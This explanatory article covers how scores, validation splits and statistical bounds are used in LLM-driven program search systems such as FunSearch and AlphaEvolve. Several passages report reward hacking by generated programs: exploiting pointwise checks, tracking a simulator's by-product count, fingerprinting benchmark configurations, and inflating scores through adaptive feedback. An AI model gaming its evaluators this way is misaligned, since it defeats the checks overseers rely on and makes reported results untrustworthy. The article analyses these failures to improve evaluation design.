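# Reward and validation signals in automated program search

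## How automated program search uses a score

In automated program search, a computer proposes many programs, runs and scores each one, and uses the scores to decide which to keep and build on. New programs come from random edits to older ones or, more recently, from a language model. Researchers have applied the method to open problems in mathematics, to packing and scheduling rules, and to code for graphics processors. The choice of score determines what kind of program the search produces and how much anyone should trust that program's score.

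The approach is older than language models. Genetic programming, which John Koza described in a 1994 article, creates new programs through random mutation and recombination and uses the better-scoring ones as parents of the next generation. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) replaced the random edits with a language model in a system named FunSearch. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single functions of 10 to 20 lines to whole files of up to hundreds of lines.

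A candidate is a program that the search proposes, and the incumbent is the best-scoring candidate so far. The evaluator is the code, data and rules used to run and score a candidate. The selection score is the number the search uses to decide which candidates survive or become parents.

### The loop, step by step

For example, FunSearch has been applied to online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a rule has to put each one into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible.

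A person supplies the evaluator and a starting program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a fixed skeleton for the routine parts and left one short function open to change. The function takes an item and the remaining space in each bin and returns a priority for each bin. They started from best fit, the standard rule that puts an item in the fullest bin with room for it.

The search then proposes a new program. FunSearch draws two earlier programs from its database, orders them from lower to higher score, and asks the language model to write the next version in the series. AlphaEvolve's prompts also include the scores themselves. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the prompt lists an average score of 0.513 for an earlier image classifier and 0.624 for the current one.

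Genetic programming creates candidate programs by following rules for random edits instead of prompting a language model. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* compares the two methods on a combinatorics problem. Two of five runs with the usual language model found the full-size solution, while random mutation stalled well short of it even after 50 million programs. Random mutation still did better than the researchers had expected. They credited the program skeleton and the evolutionary machinery, so scoring and selection evidently contribute a good deal whether the edits are random or written by a language model.

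The evaluator runs the candidate in a sandbox, a sealed environment with limits on time and memory (300 seconds and 5 gigabytes for bin packing). It discards the candidate if it crashes, exceeds a limit or produces an invalid packing. Each remaining candidate receives one score per problem instance, in this case the negative of the number of bins it used, and the evaluator combines these scores into a single number, for instance by taking the mean. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes a more graded evaluation. The evaluator first checks syntax and safety, and gives a huge fixed penalty for failure. It then runs functional tests, and the share the candidate passes counts towards its score. It measures speed or cost only for code that works. The evaluator returns an overall score, the sub-scores and the error logs, and the logs go into later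 prompts.

To choose parents, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every instance, then draws a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a "temperature". The temperature starts at 0.1, falls towards zero over 30,000 programs, then resets. At a temperature of 0.1, a group that uses one fewer bin per instance on average than another is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to supply a parent. Small differences in score therefore strongly affect which programs become parents, even when those differences come from luck rather than better packing. To keep some variety, FunSearch runs ten separate populations, or islands. Every four hours, it clears the five islands with the lowest best scores and restarts each from a top program on a surviving island.

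The search loop repeats until its budget runs out. FunSearch's published results took on the order of a million samples from the language model. Someone then has to choose which program to return, and the obvious choice is the incumbent, the best-scoring program found so far.

### Four jobs for one number

In that account the score does four separate jobs:

- It guides proposals, because the prompt contains high-scoring programs and sometimes their scores.
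- It chooses survivors, which go on to be parents.
- It chooses the program that the search returns.
- It reports how good that program is.

One number can safely serve all four purposes when it is exact. FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors lie on a line. The evaluator checks that a set is valid and returns its size. FunSearch found a set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large, but selecting the best run doesn't weaken the result, because anybody can check that the set is valid regardless of how many runs failed.

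In bin packing, by contrast, the claim is about items that have not arrived yet, and the score only estimates how the rule will do on them. If luck, a quirk of the instances or a bug makes one candidate's estimate too high, that candidate gets more descendants. If the cause was a quirk or a bug, the descendants inherit it, and the final choice favours whichever of them gains most from it. The report then repeats the inflated score, since the loop never makes a second, independent measurement.

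Even an accurate best score does not show how the search reached it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of evolutionary coding agents. They point out that a high score can come from a new algorithm, re-tuned constants, a recombination of ideas the language model already had, or overfitting to the evaluator. To find out which, they had to go back through the record of each run and test the intermediate programs.

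The natural response is to use different measurements for different jobs, and engineers already do some of this to reduce costs. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* describes deployments that use a cheap measurement to guide the search and an expensive one to confirm the winners.

### Kinds of score

How much splitting a search needs depends on the kind of score, and an exact check needs the least. When Novikov and colleagues searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, their evaluator rounded every entry of a proposed scheme to the nearest integer or half-integer, so only exactly correct schemes counted. However, a check can look exact when it isn't. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and saw candidates exploit evaluators that tested a condition such as positivity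 only at separate points. Case reports document this and other kinds of fault.

An exact check also establishes a result only for the cases it tests. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, a program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can for one problem size. The object is the result, so the program need not be useful for any other problem. In generalizer mode, the program has to work for every size n, and the evaluator tests it on a range of values. Each test may be exact, but together they cover only a sample of values, so they can't prove the claim for all n. For one family of constructions, the researchers proved the general claim with a formal, machine-checked proof.

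The score is usually a program's error on sampled instances, as in bin packing. It is accurate for those instances but an uncertain guide to the program's performance on others.

A score based on measured speed is noisy, because the same program takes a slightly different time on each run. Google Cloud advises warming up the hardware and timing the program several times. It also advises checking correctness first, because a fast program that returns wrong answers is easy to write.

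A simulation replaces direct measurement when real conditions are too costly or too erratic to measure. Google Cloud recommends replaying fixed scenarios with fixed random seeds so that the same candidate always gets the same score. This removes the noise, but because every candidate faces the same scenarios, candidates can more easily fit them by accident. Even a perfectly repeatable simulation may be a poor model of the world.

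A language model can judge qualities that are hard to express as a formula. AlphaEvolve, for instance, can use one to grade a program's simplicity. Google Cloud warns that such a judge is slow, noisy and "quick to reward-hack", and advises against using it for the live score. It suggests instead having an expert choose between pairs of outputs, fitting a statistical model to the choices, and scoring with that model. The resulting scores are repeatable, but they only approximate the expert's judgement, and the search may produce outputs very different from the pairs the expert saw.

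### Data splits, and three ways to be misled

For every kind of score except the fully exact one, the standard protection is to divide the data into three sets. Scores on the training set guide the search. Scores on the validation set are not fed back to the search, but determine which of the programs it found is returned. The test set is used once, after that choice, to estimate how good the returned program is. "Held-out error" means error on instances outside the training set, so it can refer to either validation or test data, and the difference is important.

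FunSearch's bin-packing experiment used training, validation and test sets. The training set was 20 generated problems of 120 items each, and the validation set was 20 problems of 250 items. The test sets were four public benchmarks of 20 problems each, with 120, 250, 500 and 1,000 items. On the smallest problems, the returned rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81% for best fit. On the largest, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%. The rule's advantage clearly carries over to longer problems. However, all the sets draw item sizes from the same range, so the test doesn't show how the rule would perform for a warehouse with a different mix of items.

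The generalization gap is the difference between a program's score during selection and its score on new data. Overfitting, selection bias and reward hacking can each cause this gap, and they require different remedies.

Overfitting means doing well on the measured instances through features that do not carry over to new ones. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on the public score of a programming contest and re-scored them on the contest's private tests. On one problem, the system ShinkaEvolve had raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606. They count the loss as overfitting, though chance could also have contributed to a single reversal like this.

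Selection bias, or the winner's curse, is the upward error in the winner's score that comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. It can occur even when no program is flawed. If 100 programs each answer 20 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, the best will usually get 15 or more right, an apparent accuracy of at least 75%, but it will average 10 right on 20 new questions. The size of the error can be calculated from the number of candidates and the noise.

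Reward hacking means raising the score through a fault in the evaluator without doing the intended task. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic*, used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that keeps falling, with some allowance for delays, as a geometric procedure simplifies a complicated shape. In the first few runs, candidate functions exploited a count of by-products that the simulator had left in their input. The count reflects how long the procedure has been running, so a function could fall as required by tracking the count and ignoring the shape. More data would not have fixed this, so Bérczi had to change the candidates' input. In configuration fingerprinting, a closely related problem, a program behaves differently on the configurations the evaluator measures than on others. For example, a sorting routine might have a special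 shortcut for the three list lengths in the benchmark.

### Three programs, and then a fourth

In this constructed example, a program receives a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and must answer yes or no. The training set has 100 numbers with known answers, and a held-out set has another 100, used for now as validation data. Error is the share of wrong answers. The search has found a lookup table that stores the training answers and gives arbitrary answers for all other numbers, a wiggly curve that fits nearly every training case, and a simple rule.

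| Candidate | Training error | Held-out error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wiggly curve | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Simple rule | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The lookup table has the lowest training error but performs worst of the three on new data. The simple rule has the best sum, so it seems sensible to use the sum as the selection score and continue the search.

The sum stops working over many rounds. Suppose a search starts with the lookup table and flips its answers for numbers outside the training set, one at a time. Each flip lowers the sum by 0.01 if it corrects a held-out answer, raises it by 0.01 if it makes a correct held-out answer wrong, and leaves it unchanged if the number is in neither set. The search keeps every flip that lowers the sum and undoes every flip that raises it. After at most 900 flips, the table gives the right answer for all 100 held-out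 numbers and scores (0, 0), which beats the simple rule. Its error on the 800 numbers in neither set is still 0.50.

Nobody showed this program the held-out answers, but the score revealed them one at a time. The search must preserve the table's lineage while it scores worse than the simple rule, but islands exist for this purpose, and a real search runs for far more than 900 rounds. The simple rule could also reach (0, 0) by memorising its eleven exceptions. The selection score would then rate the two programs equally, although the simple rule would still err by about 0.06 on new numbers.

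When the two sets are the same size, ranking candidates by the sum of the two errors is the same as ranking them by their error on all 200 instances pooled together. Including held-out error in the selection score therefore turns the held-out instances into training data. The search gains a larger training set, which is useful, but it no longer has a validation set. Scoring new candidates on the same data after earlier scores on that data have influenced them is called adaptive reuse, and there are theoretical limits on how much of it a data set can tolerate.

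Something similar happened by hand in Bérczi's project. One evolved function was correct on all 71 test cases. Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture about it, enlarged the benchmark to 100 cases, including counterexamples, and evolved a new function that was correct on all 100. This was a reasonable way to make progress, but the cases that had revealed the earlier function's flaw now guided the search for its replacement. The new perfect score was therefore also a training score, and Bérczi offers the resulting claims as conjectures.

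### Four designs

The experiments on this question mostly compare four arrangements. In each, an unbiased score for the returned program still has to come from a test set that was not used to guide the search or to choose the program.

- Training error alone. The same instances guide proposals, choose survivors and choose the program returned. This is the cheapest design, and in the example it returns the lookup table.
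- Training plus held-out error in one score. This picks well among candidates that arose without it, and less well the longer the search runs on it. Google Cloud's advice for scoring machine-learning models comes close to this design. It has the evaluator score candidates on held-out or freshly generated data and then re-validate the winners on "the held-out set", which adds no independent check if the set is the same one.
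- Training error to guide, validation error to choose. FunSearch did this for bin packing. The search cannot adapt to validation data that never reach it, although picking the best of many candidates on the validation set brings back some selection bias. The design also cannot rescue a search that has bred nothing but lookup tables, because validation can only choose from what training error let through.
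- Fresh instances each round. Memorising an instance gains nothing if it never comes back. The design needs a generator or a very large supply of data, and it makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. An incumbent that happened to draw easy instances can hold off better rivals until the evaluator scores it again.

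## Theory: choosing the best of many scored programs

The theory is simplest when the search does not use validation data. Suppose a search produces k fixed candidates. The evaluator then scores each one on a validation set, and the search returns the highest scorer. In this setting, one can calculate how much the winner's score overstates its quality on average, and bound the error in all k scores.

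### Why the winner's score is too high

A program's validation score is its true quality plus an error that depends on which instances were sampled for the validation set. For a program fixed in advance, this error averages zero over many possible validation sets. The winning program's error is positive on average, because a program is more likely to score highest when its error is positive.

Suppose all k programs are equally good, and their errors are independent normal draws with standard deviation s. The winner is then simply the program with the largest error, and on average its score is too high by

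bias = s × E(k),

where E(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. E(k) is 0 for one program, 1.16 for five, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000.

If 50 programs each have a true accuracy of 50% on yes-or-no questions, and each is tested on its own set of 90 questions, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is sqrt(0.5 × 0.5 / 90), or 0.053. The highest measured accuracy will be about 2.25 standard deviations above the true accuracy. This is a bias of about 0.12, so the best program will appear to be about 62% accurate. With 1,000 programs, the best would appear to be about 67% accurate. Using four times as many questions would halve the bias.

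A common approximation for E(k) is sqrt(2 ln k). Hu and Tang point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) that this is accurate only for large k. For four programs it gives 1.67, but the true value is 1.03.

In the coin-flipping example, all the programs are equally good, so the choice does no harm and only the reported score is wrong. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, distinguish selection bias from over-fitting in selection, which means picking a program noticeably worse than the best one available. A search can have a lot of selection bias and very little over-fitting of this kind.

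The bias can also arise with a single candidate, if the search keeps it only when it beats the incumbent. Hu and Tang analyze a candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the measurement error. It is accepted about 16% of the time, and its measured gain is then too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

### Unequal programs and shared errors

Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller. If true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation q, the winner's score exceeds the average candidate's by sqrt(q² + s²) × E(k). Hu and Tang show that a share q²/(q² + s²) of that gap reflects real quality and the rest is bias. In the example with 50 programs, if q equals the noise level of 0.053, the gap is about 0.17. Half of it reflects real quality, so the bias falls from 0.12 to 0.08.

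The formula for how much of a winner's lead is real was tested on language models that rewrote their own instructions, four rewrites at a time. Every rewrite was scored on 600 held-out questions. Each winner was picked using 8 to 256 of those questions, and its lead was measured again on the rest. Across nine settings and these selection sizes, the predicted real share of the lead differed from the observed share by 0.064 on average. The formula overestimated the real share where a few rewrites were disastrous, because quality then doesn't follow a normal curve. When 16 questions were used to pick the winner, 1 to 51% of its lead was real.

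When one candidate is far better than the others, the bias nearly disappears, because that candidate is chosen whatever the error in its score. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes the same effect as data accumulate, with the bias growing while the candidates are close and levelling off once one is clearly ahead. According to *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013), the bias is never negative, however unequal the candidates are, meaning that the highest of several sample averages is on average at least as high as the true value of the best candidate.

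Errors are also rarely independent, because the evaluator usually scores all candidates on the same instances. If those instances are unusually easy, every score goes up together and the ranking doesn't change. The selection bias comes only from the part of the error that differs between candidates. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the bias in the equal-quality case is multiplied by sqrt(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The shared part of the error would average out over many validation sets, but a search has only one, so the shared error can still make the reported score too high or too low.

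The reduction can be large. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied their own system for choosing machine-learning models, which had mistakenly scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best result. The measured bias reached only 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of what s × sqrt(2 ln k) predicts. They attribute the gap to the shared test rows. Correlation between the candidates' scores would have to be about 0.96 to shrink the bias fivefold on its own, so unequal quality and the crude shortcut for E(k) probably contributed too. A calculation that assumes equal, independent candidates is therefore better treated as a warning level than as an estimate.

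### A ceiling on every error at once

The bias formula depends on the shape of the noise, which may be unknown. A second calculation needs only much weaker assumptions: each instance gives a score between 0 and 1, the m validation instances are drawn independently from the same source, and the programs were fixed before anyone looked at those instances.

For a single program, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average score on m instances differs from its true average by t or more:

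chance ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

With k programs, the chance that at least one of them is off by t or more is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. This step, the union bound, gives 2k exp(−2mt²). Setting that equal to a tolerated failure probability d and solving for t gives

t = sqrt( ln(2k/d) / (2m) ).

With probability at least 1 − d, all k scores are within t of their true values. This guarantee still applies to the program with the best score, because that program is one of the k. The programs' errors can be correlated in any way, because the union bound does not require independence.

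For 1,000 programs and d = 0.05, t is 0.23 with 100 validation instances and 0.07 with 1,000. The returned program can be worse than the best candidate by up to 2t, because its score may be too high by t and the best candidate's score too low by t. For the 50 coin-flippers with 90 questions each, t is 0.21, while the average bias is 0.12. t is larger because it is an upper bound that must hold for at least 95% of validation sets and for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

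The error bound t depends on the number of programs only through its logarithm. The chance of a large error falls exponentially as the number of instances m grows, so adding a fixed number of instances is enough to offset multiplying the number of programs by a given factor. At m = 1,000, going from 1,000 programs to a million raises t from 0.07 to 0.09, and about 65% more instances would bring it back to 0.07. Halving t, by contrast, takes four times as many instances.

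Program length does not affect the bound on the gap between a program's validation score and its expected score on new instances. Once a program is fixed, running it on m validation instances produces m numbers between 0 and 1, whether it has one line or ten thousand. A long program can memorise more of its training data, but not validation instances that the search never used.

### LLM-PV: five proposals and a validation set

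*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method, LLM-PV, that fits this theory closely. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the hypothesis with the lowest error on a sample. LLM-PV gives a language model 100 labelled training examples and prompts it for a short Python function that reproduces the labels. It repeats the request up to five times, never including validation results in the prompt. It discards duplicates and programs that fail to run, and returns the program with the lowest error on 100 validation examples.

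Their guarantee adds a condition on the source of the programs. Let p be the chance that one proposal has a true error of at most e. If k is large enough that (1 − p)^k is at most d/2, then with probability at least 1 − d the returned program has a true error of at most

e + 2 sqrt( ln(4k/d) / (2m) ).

The 4 replaces the earlier 2 because half of the failure probability now covers the chance that no good program is found. The argument doesn't require trusting the language model's judgement, but p must be reasonably large, and nobody knows its value in advance.

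At the sizes used in the experiments (k = 5, m = 100) and d = 0.05, the second term is 0.35, and more than half of the proposals would have to be good for the condition to hold. This is a weak guarantee on a yes-or-no task where guessing has an error of 0.50. A tighter bound holds if the winner makes no validation mistakes, as is always true of an exactly correct program. A program with true error above e gets all m independent instances right with probability below exp(−em), so by the union bound a flawless winner has a true error of at most ln(k/d)/m with probability 1 − d, which is 0.046 here.

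Singhal and colleagues ran LLM-PV on 13 yes-or-no tasks and tested the programs it returned on 10,000 further examples. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for six of the tasks, with inputs of length 100. OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking wrote the LLM-PV programs, with and without tools for running code. The genetic programming baseline evolved logical expressions for 80 generations and selected them by training accuracy minus a small penalty for size.

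| Task | Genetic programming | LLM-PV, no tools | LLM-PV, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of ones at ten hidden positions | 54.0 | 50.4 | 100 |
| Palindromes | 87.1 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Correctly nested brackets | 51.9 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Prime numbers | 51.7 | 52.9 | 100 |
| Whether the number plus 47 is prime | 53.5 | 64.0 | 80.6 |
| Parity of a cryptographic hash | 49.0 | 50.2 | 50.1 |

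With tools, LLM-PV reached 100% on ten of the 13 tasks. Without them, it stayed below 54% on eight. The validation procedure was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the proposals, as expected from the condition on p. With tools, the model could write, run and revise code before submitting each proposal. This inner search does not increase k as long as it uses only training examples.

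Training accuracy alone would have been a poor way to choose a program. On a cellular automata task with 100 labelled examples, LLM-PV returned a program with 100% training accuracy but 50.1% test accuracy. With 200 examples, it found the exact rule. However, these comparisons don't show how much validation contributed, because none of them varies only the selection method while keeping the same proposed programs.

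The tasks also suit the method unusually well, because most have a short exact rule and some, such as testing for primes, are textbook exercises that a language model has surely seen. On five ordinary tabular data sets, with inputs rescaled to make the data harder to recognise, LLM-PV had the best accuracy on one and was close to standard methods on the others.

### Kernel Autoresearch: freezing programs before validation

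LLM-PV draws its proposals independently. Most program searches build new candidates from old ones, and the finite-class bound also holds for these searches as long as the feedback comes only from training data. Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) designed the system in *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* to meet this condition.

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A Gaussian process is a standard statistical model that uses a kernel to predict the output at a new input from the outputs at known ones. In Kernel Autoresearch, coding agents write kernels as programs, tune them on training tasks and revise earlier programs from an archive. When the search ends, the system freezes every program in the archive, scores each on validation tasks that the search never used, and returns the best. It then runs the test tasks once.

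Their Proposition 3 states the resulting guarantee. With N frozen programs, m independent validation tasks and errors between 0 and L, the expected error of the returned program exceeds that of the best frozen program by at most

L × sqrt( 2 ln(2N/d) / m )

with probability at least 1 − d. This is the 2t from the finite-class bound, rescaled to errors that run up to L. In the first campaign the agents used 482 parameter-tuning trials to produce ten accepted programs. Only the ten count towards N.

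For that campaign, with N = 10, m = 50 and d = 0.05, Suwandi and colleagues calculate a gap of 0.49 L, about half the possible range. Reducing it to 0.1 L would take around 1,200 validation tasks. Their error measure also has no built-in maximum, so they describe the proposition as conditional rather than as a certificate for their results. The two best programs in the campaign had validation errors of 0.540 and 0.553, a difference far too small for the bound to resolve. Comparing two programs task by task is more sensitive because the difficulty of each task affects both programs and largely cancels out. Suwandi and colleagues rely on these paired comparisons to judge which kernel is better.

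The experiments went beyond the guarantee, because the test tasks came from different sources than the validation tasks:

- **Test functions for optimisation.** Search and validation used five families of functions, and the final test used six others. Seven campaigns with a group of three language models produced seven different kernels, six of which beat the strongest standard kernel, with an average improvement of 3% over all seven. Seven campaigns with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on it by 5.8 to 11.2%.
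- **Greenhouse-gas records.** Search and validation used three gases, and the test used three others. The kernel chosen by validation came first among 58 frozen candidates on two of the test records, CFC-11 and CFC-12. The candidate that looked best in hindsight on the third record, SF6, lost to it on every CFC window.
- **Enzyme reactions.** Search used ten types of reaction and the test used five others. Five of nine campaigns had clearly lower validation error than the rest, and all five of their kernels reduced error on every new reaction type. The kernel chosen by validation had about 25% less error than the standard one.
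- **Blood glucose.** Search used simulated children, validation adolescents, and the test adults. With two training episodes per patient, the five discovered kernels cut error by 38 to 67% against the strongest tuned reference. With six episodes the reduction was 0 to 23%.

The SF6 result is a small example of the problem with picking a winner by its test score. Together, the experiments are much better evidence for these kernels than the bound is. The bound's practical use was in the design, where it gave a reason to withhold validation scores from the agents.

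### Bounds that charge for program length

If a search uses all its data for feedback and keeps none back, its candidates depend on the very instances that score them. One remedy is to make the union bound cover every program the search might have written. With an alphabet of A symbols there are A^L programs of length L, and the logarithm of that number is L ln A. Singhal and colleagues give the standard result for a search that tries programs in order of length until one fits all m instances. If some program of length L computes the correct rule, then with probability at least 1 − d the returned program has a true error of at most

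[ L ln A + ln(2L²/d) ] / m.

Under this bound, longer programs require more instances. For a 100-character program over 128 symbols and d = 0.05, the numerator is about 498, so the search needs nearly 5,000 instances to guarantee an error below 0.10. If the program selected from 1,000 frozen programs makes no validation errors, about 100 validation instances give the same guarantee. For the task with ten hidden positions, Singhal and colleagues calculate that the length-based bound guarantees nothing at 200 examples, though LLM-PV recovered the exact rule from that many.

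Length-based bounds have the advantage of covering every program of a given length that fits the data, regardless of how the search found the program or how often it reused the same instances.

### Where the guarantees stop

All of these results concern new instances from the same source as the old ones, but a change of source can easily matter more than selection. In the first Kernel Autoresearch campaign, the error of the chosen kernel rose from 0.540 on validation to 0.601 on the test families. The error of the strongest standard kernel, which was not chosen using validation, rose by the same amount, from 0.551 to 0.612. The increase therefore came from the new functions being harder to predict, rather than from selecting the best kernel on validation.

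Dependence between the data sets is a related problem, though the number of candidates does not affect the error it causes. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on when to accept updates to predictive models, lists data leakage separately from selection bias. For instance, rows from the same patient may appear on both sides of a split, or later information may reach an earlier stage. Suwandi and colleagues acknowledge a mild case in their greenhouse-gas experiment, where some time windows overlap.

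The guarantees also concern the score the evaluator returns, whatever that score measures. A valid kernel must satisfy a mathematical condition on every set of inputs, but an evaluator can test only some of them. Suwandi and colleagues asked language models for 40 unrestricted kernel programs, and 35 passed a screen on random inputs. Broader tests then showed that 12 of the 35 were invalid. In a second batch, they showed that 18 of 31 were invalid, mostly because the programs adjusted their output using statistics of the whole input set, so the similarity of two points depended on which other points were present. Adding more random inputs of the same kind would have made the estimated pass rate on that screen more precise but would not have fixed the fault. The system avoids the problem by letting agents write only components, which trusted code assembles into a kernel in a way that preserves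 validity.

Finally, the finite-class bound requires that no candidate dep
 on the validation data. Adaptive reuse breaks this condition, as it did for the lookup table and its flipped answers. A program written in response to a validation score was not fixed in advance, so k can no longer be the number of programs scored.

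## Theory: scoring on the same data again and again

When scores influence later candidates, the union bound has to cover every program the search could have proposed, including the ones it never wrote. Suppose the search chooses each new program based only on whether each earlier one beat the incumbent. There is one possible first program, and each result can lead to a different next program, so there are two possible second programs, four possible third programs, and so on. After ten rounds, the search has scored ten of the 1,023 possible programs, and the data determined which ten.

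The earlier guarantee still holds if k counts all possible programs, but k now doubles with every yes-or-no answer. The error bound depends on the logarithm of k, so the number of instances needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### The feedback tree

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) analyzes repeated scoring on the same data for a search in which a language model repeatedly revises one incumbent program. The evaluator has N independent random instances and scores each program by its average payoff on them, which lies in a range of width B. After each round, it returns one of a finite number of messages. K is the total length of this feedback in bits, so ten yes-or-no answers make K = 10.

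The proof first fixes the random choices the language model makes when sampling text. These choices are independent of the evaluation instances, so the instances remain random. The same feedback now always leads to the same next program, so the possible runs of the search form a tree. The first proposal is at the root, each branch is a message the evaluator might return, and each node holds the program the search would write after the messages on the path to it. Counting the starting incumbent, there are at most 2^(K+1) programs.

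Drawing this tree doesn't require looking at the instances. Every program in it is therefore fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one. The union bound over all the nodes then shows that, with probability at least 1 − b, no program's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

r = B × sqrt( ((K + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/b)) / (2N) ).

A real run follows one path through the tree, so the bound covers every program the run scores. This holds for any proposer, regardless of its ability or objective.

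K has to include everything that depends on the evaluation instances and reaches the search, including error logs. It also has to include the choice of parents, because a language model that never sees a score still receives information about the instances through the earlier programs the search chooses to put in its prompt.

### Ten rounds on three configurations

Gallego applies the bound to a benchmark for GPU code, in which an instance is a configuration, such as a problem size, with its input data. Each task used three configurations to guide the search. For ten rounds of one-bit feedback and b = 0.05, r is about 1.33B. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, because two scores can never differ by more than B. Reducing r to 0.1B would take about 530 configurations.

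The real evaluator returned more than one bit per round, because it reported a speed for each of the three configurations. At 64 bits per speed, ten rounds give 1,920 bits, which makes r 14.9B. Reducing r to 0.1B would take about 67,000 configurations, assuming K stays at 1,920. If the evaluator also reported a speed for every added configuration, K would grow in proportion to N and r would stay near 14.9B.

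The calculation also assumes that the configurations are random draws. The benchmark used a small fixed grid, so the bound would not strictly apply even if r were small.

At an accuracy of 0.1B, each extra bit of feedback requires about 35 more instances. With 1,000 programs fixed in advance and 1,000 instances, the error bound was 0.07. If each program instead depends on yes-or-no answers about the earlier ones, the bound rises to 0.59. At one bit per round, a million rounds, roughly the scale of FunSearch's published runs, would need about 35 million instances for an accuracy of 0.1.

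Some of this penalty comes from overcounting the information in the feedback. An average over 1,000 pass-or-fail instances can take only 1,001 values, which is about 10 bits rather than 64. The count can be reduced further because most answers in a long search are "no improvement".

### Counting only the improvements

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, study a search that is told only whether each model beat the best so far. The search runs for at most 50 rounds and stops after seven improvements. The positions of the improvements determine the whole history. The first model always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six, compared with about 10^15 possible strings of 50 answers. With 5,000 validation instances and 95% confidence, the error bound is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7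 at the seventh. Gallego's formula with K = 50 gives 6.2. In their experiments, agents that received only these answers did at least as well as agents that received full scores.

*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses a similar count for coding agents that update a bank of skills. Only accepted updates change the bank, which limits the number of states the search can reach.

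*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several candidates per round. Its method, REUSE, reveals to the search only which candidate, if any, replaced the incumbent. It divides an overall error allowance, such as 5%, among all the comparisons that could arise under any history of promotions. With eight candidates per round, a comparison in round 100 after five promotions gets an allowance of about 6 × 10^-21.

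A candidate therefore needs a bigger lead over the incumbent later in the search. If the two give different results on 10% of 10,000 instances, the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect, by Sun and colleagues' formula, is about 1.2 percentage points in round 1 and 3.1 in that later round.

In 200-round searches in which a language model modified a classifier, up to 20.7% of promotions under other promotion rules were false, meaning that the new classifier was no better than the old one on 50,000 separate examples. REUSE made no false promotions. Its final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best competing methods, so false promotions in these searches evidently distorted the record of progress much more than they harmed the final classifier.

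### How yes-or-no answers can raise a score

Counting more carefully tightens the bound in special cases, but Gallego shows that the general bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The proof constructs a search whose score inflation grows at the same rate as the bound.

Suppose programs can sort instances into g equally likely groups, for example by reading a parameter at run time. A reference program gets the same score on every instance. Other programs can score h above the reference on some groups and h below it on others.

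The search arranges the groups in pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that scores h higher than the reference on one group and h lower on the other, and checks whether it beats the reference. The two programs have the same true quality because the groups are equally likely, but a finite sample usually contains more instances of one group than of the other. If five instances fall in the first group and three in the second, the submitted program's average is 2h/N higher than the reference's, so it beats the reference. Each result shows which group of a pair is larger in the evaluator's sample.

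After g/2 answers, the search writes a final program that does better on the larger group of every pair and worse on the smaller one. On new data the gains and losses cancel exactly, so its true quality hasn't changed. On the evaluator's data the gains outnumber the losses, and the measured score rises on average by at least

(h/8) × sqrt(g/N),

provided g is no more than N/4. The search used K = g/2 bits, so the inflation grows with sqrt(K/N), just as r does.

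With 48 instances and 12 groups, the search needs only six answers. If h is half the payoff range, the formula guarantees an average inflation of at least about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and Gallego's simulation gave 14. At the simulated rate, 100 answers about a set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions would make a program that is truly 50% accurate appear about 63% accurate. Picking the best of 100 fixed sets of random guesses on the same questions would give an apparent accuracy of about 54%.

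The lookup table whose answers the search flipped one at a time is an extreme version of this, in which every number has its own group. Gallego's construction needs even less adaptation, because the search can write all its questions in advance and only the final program depends on the answers.

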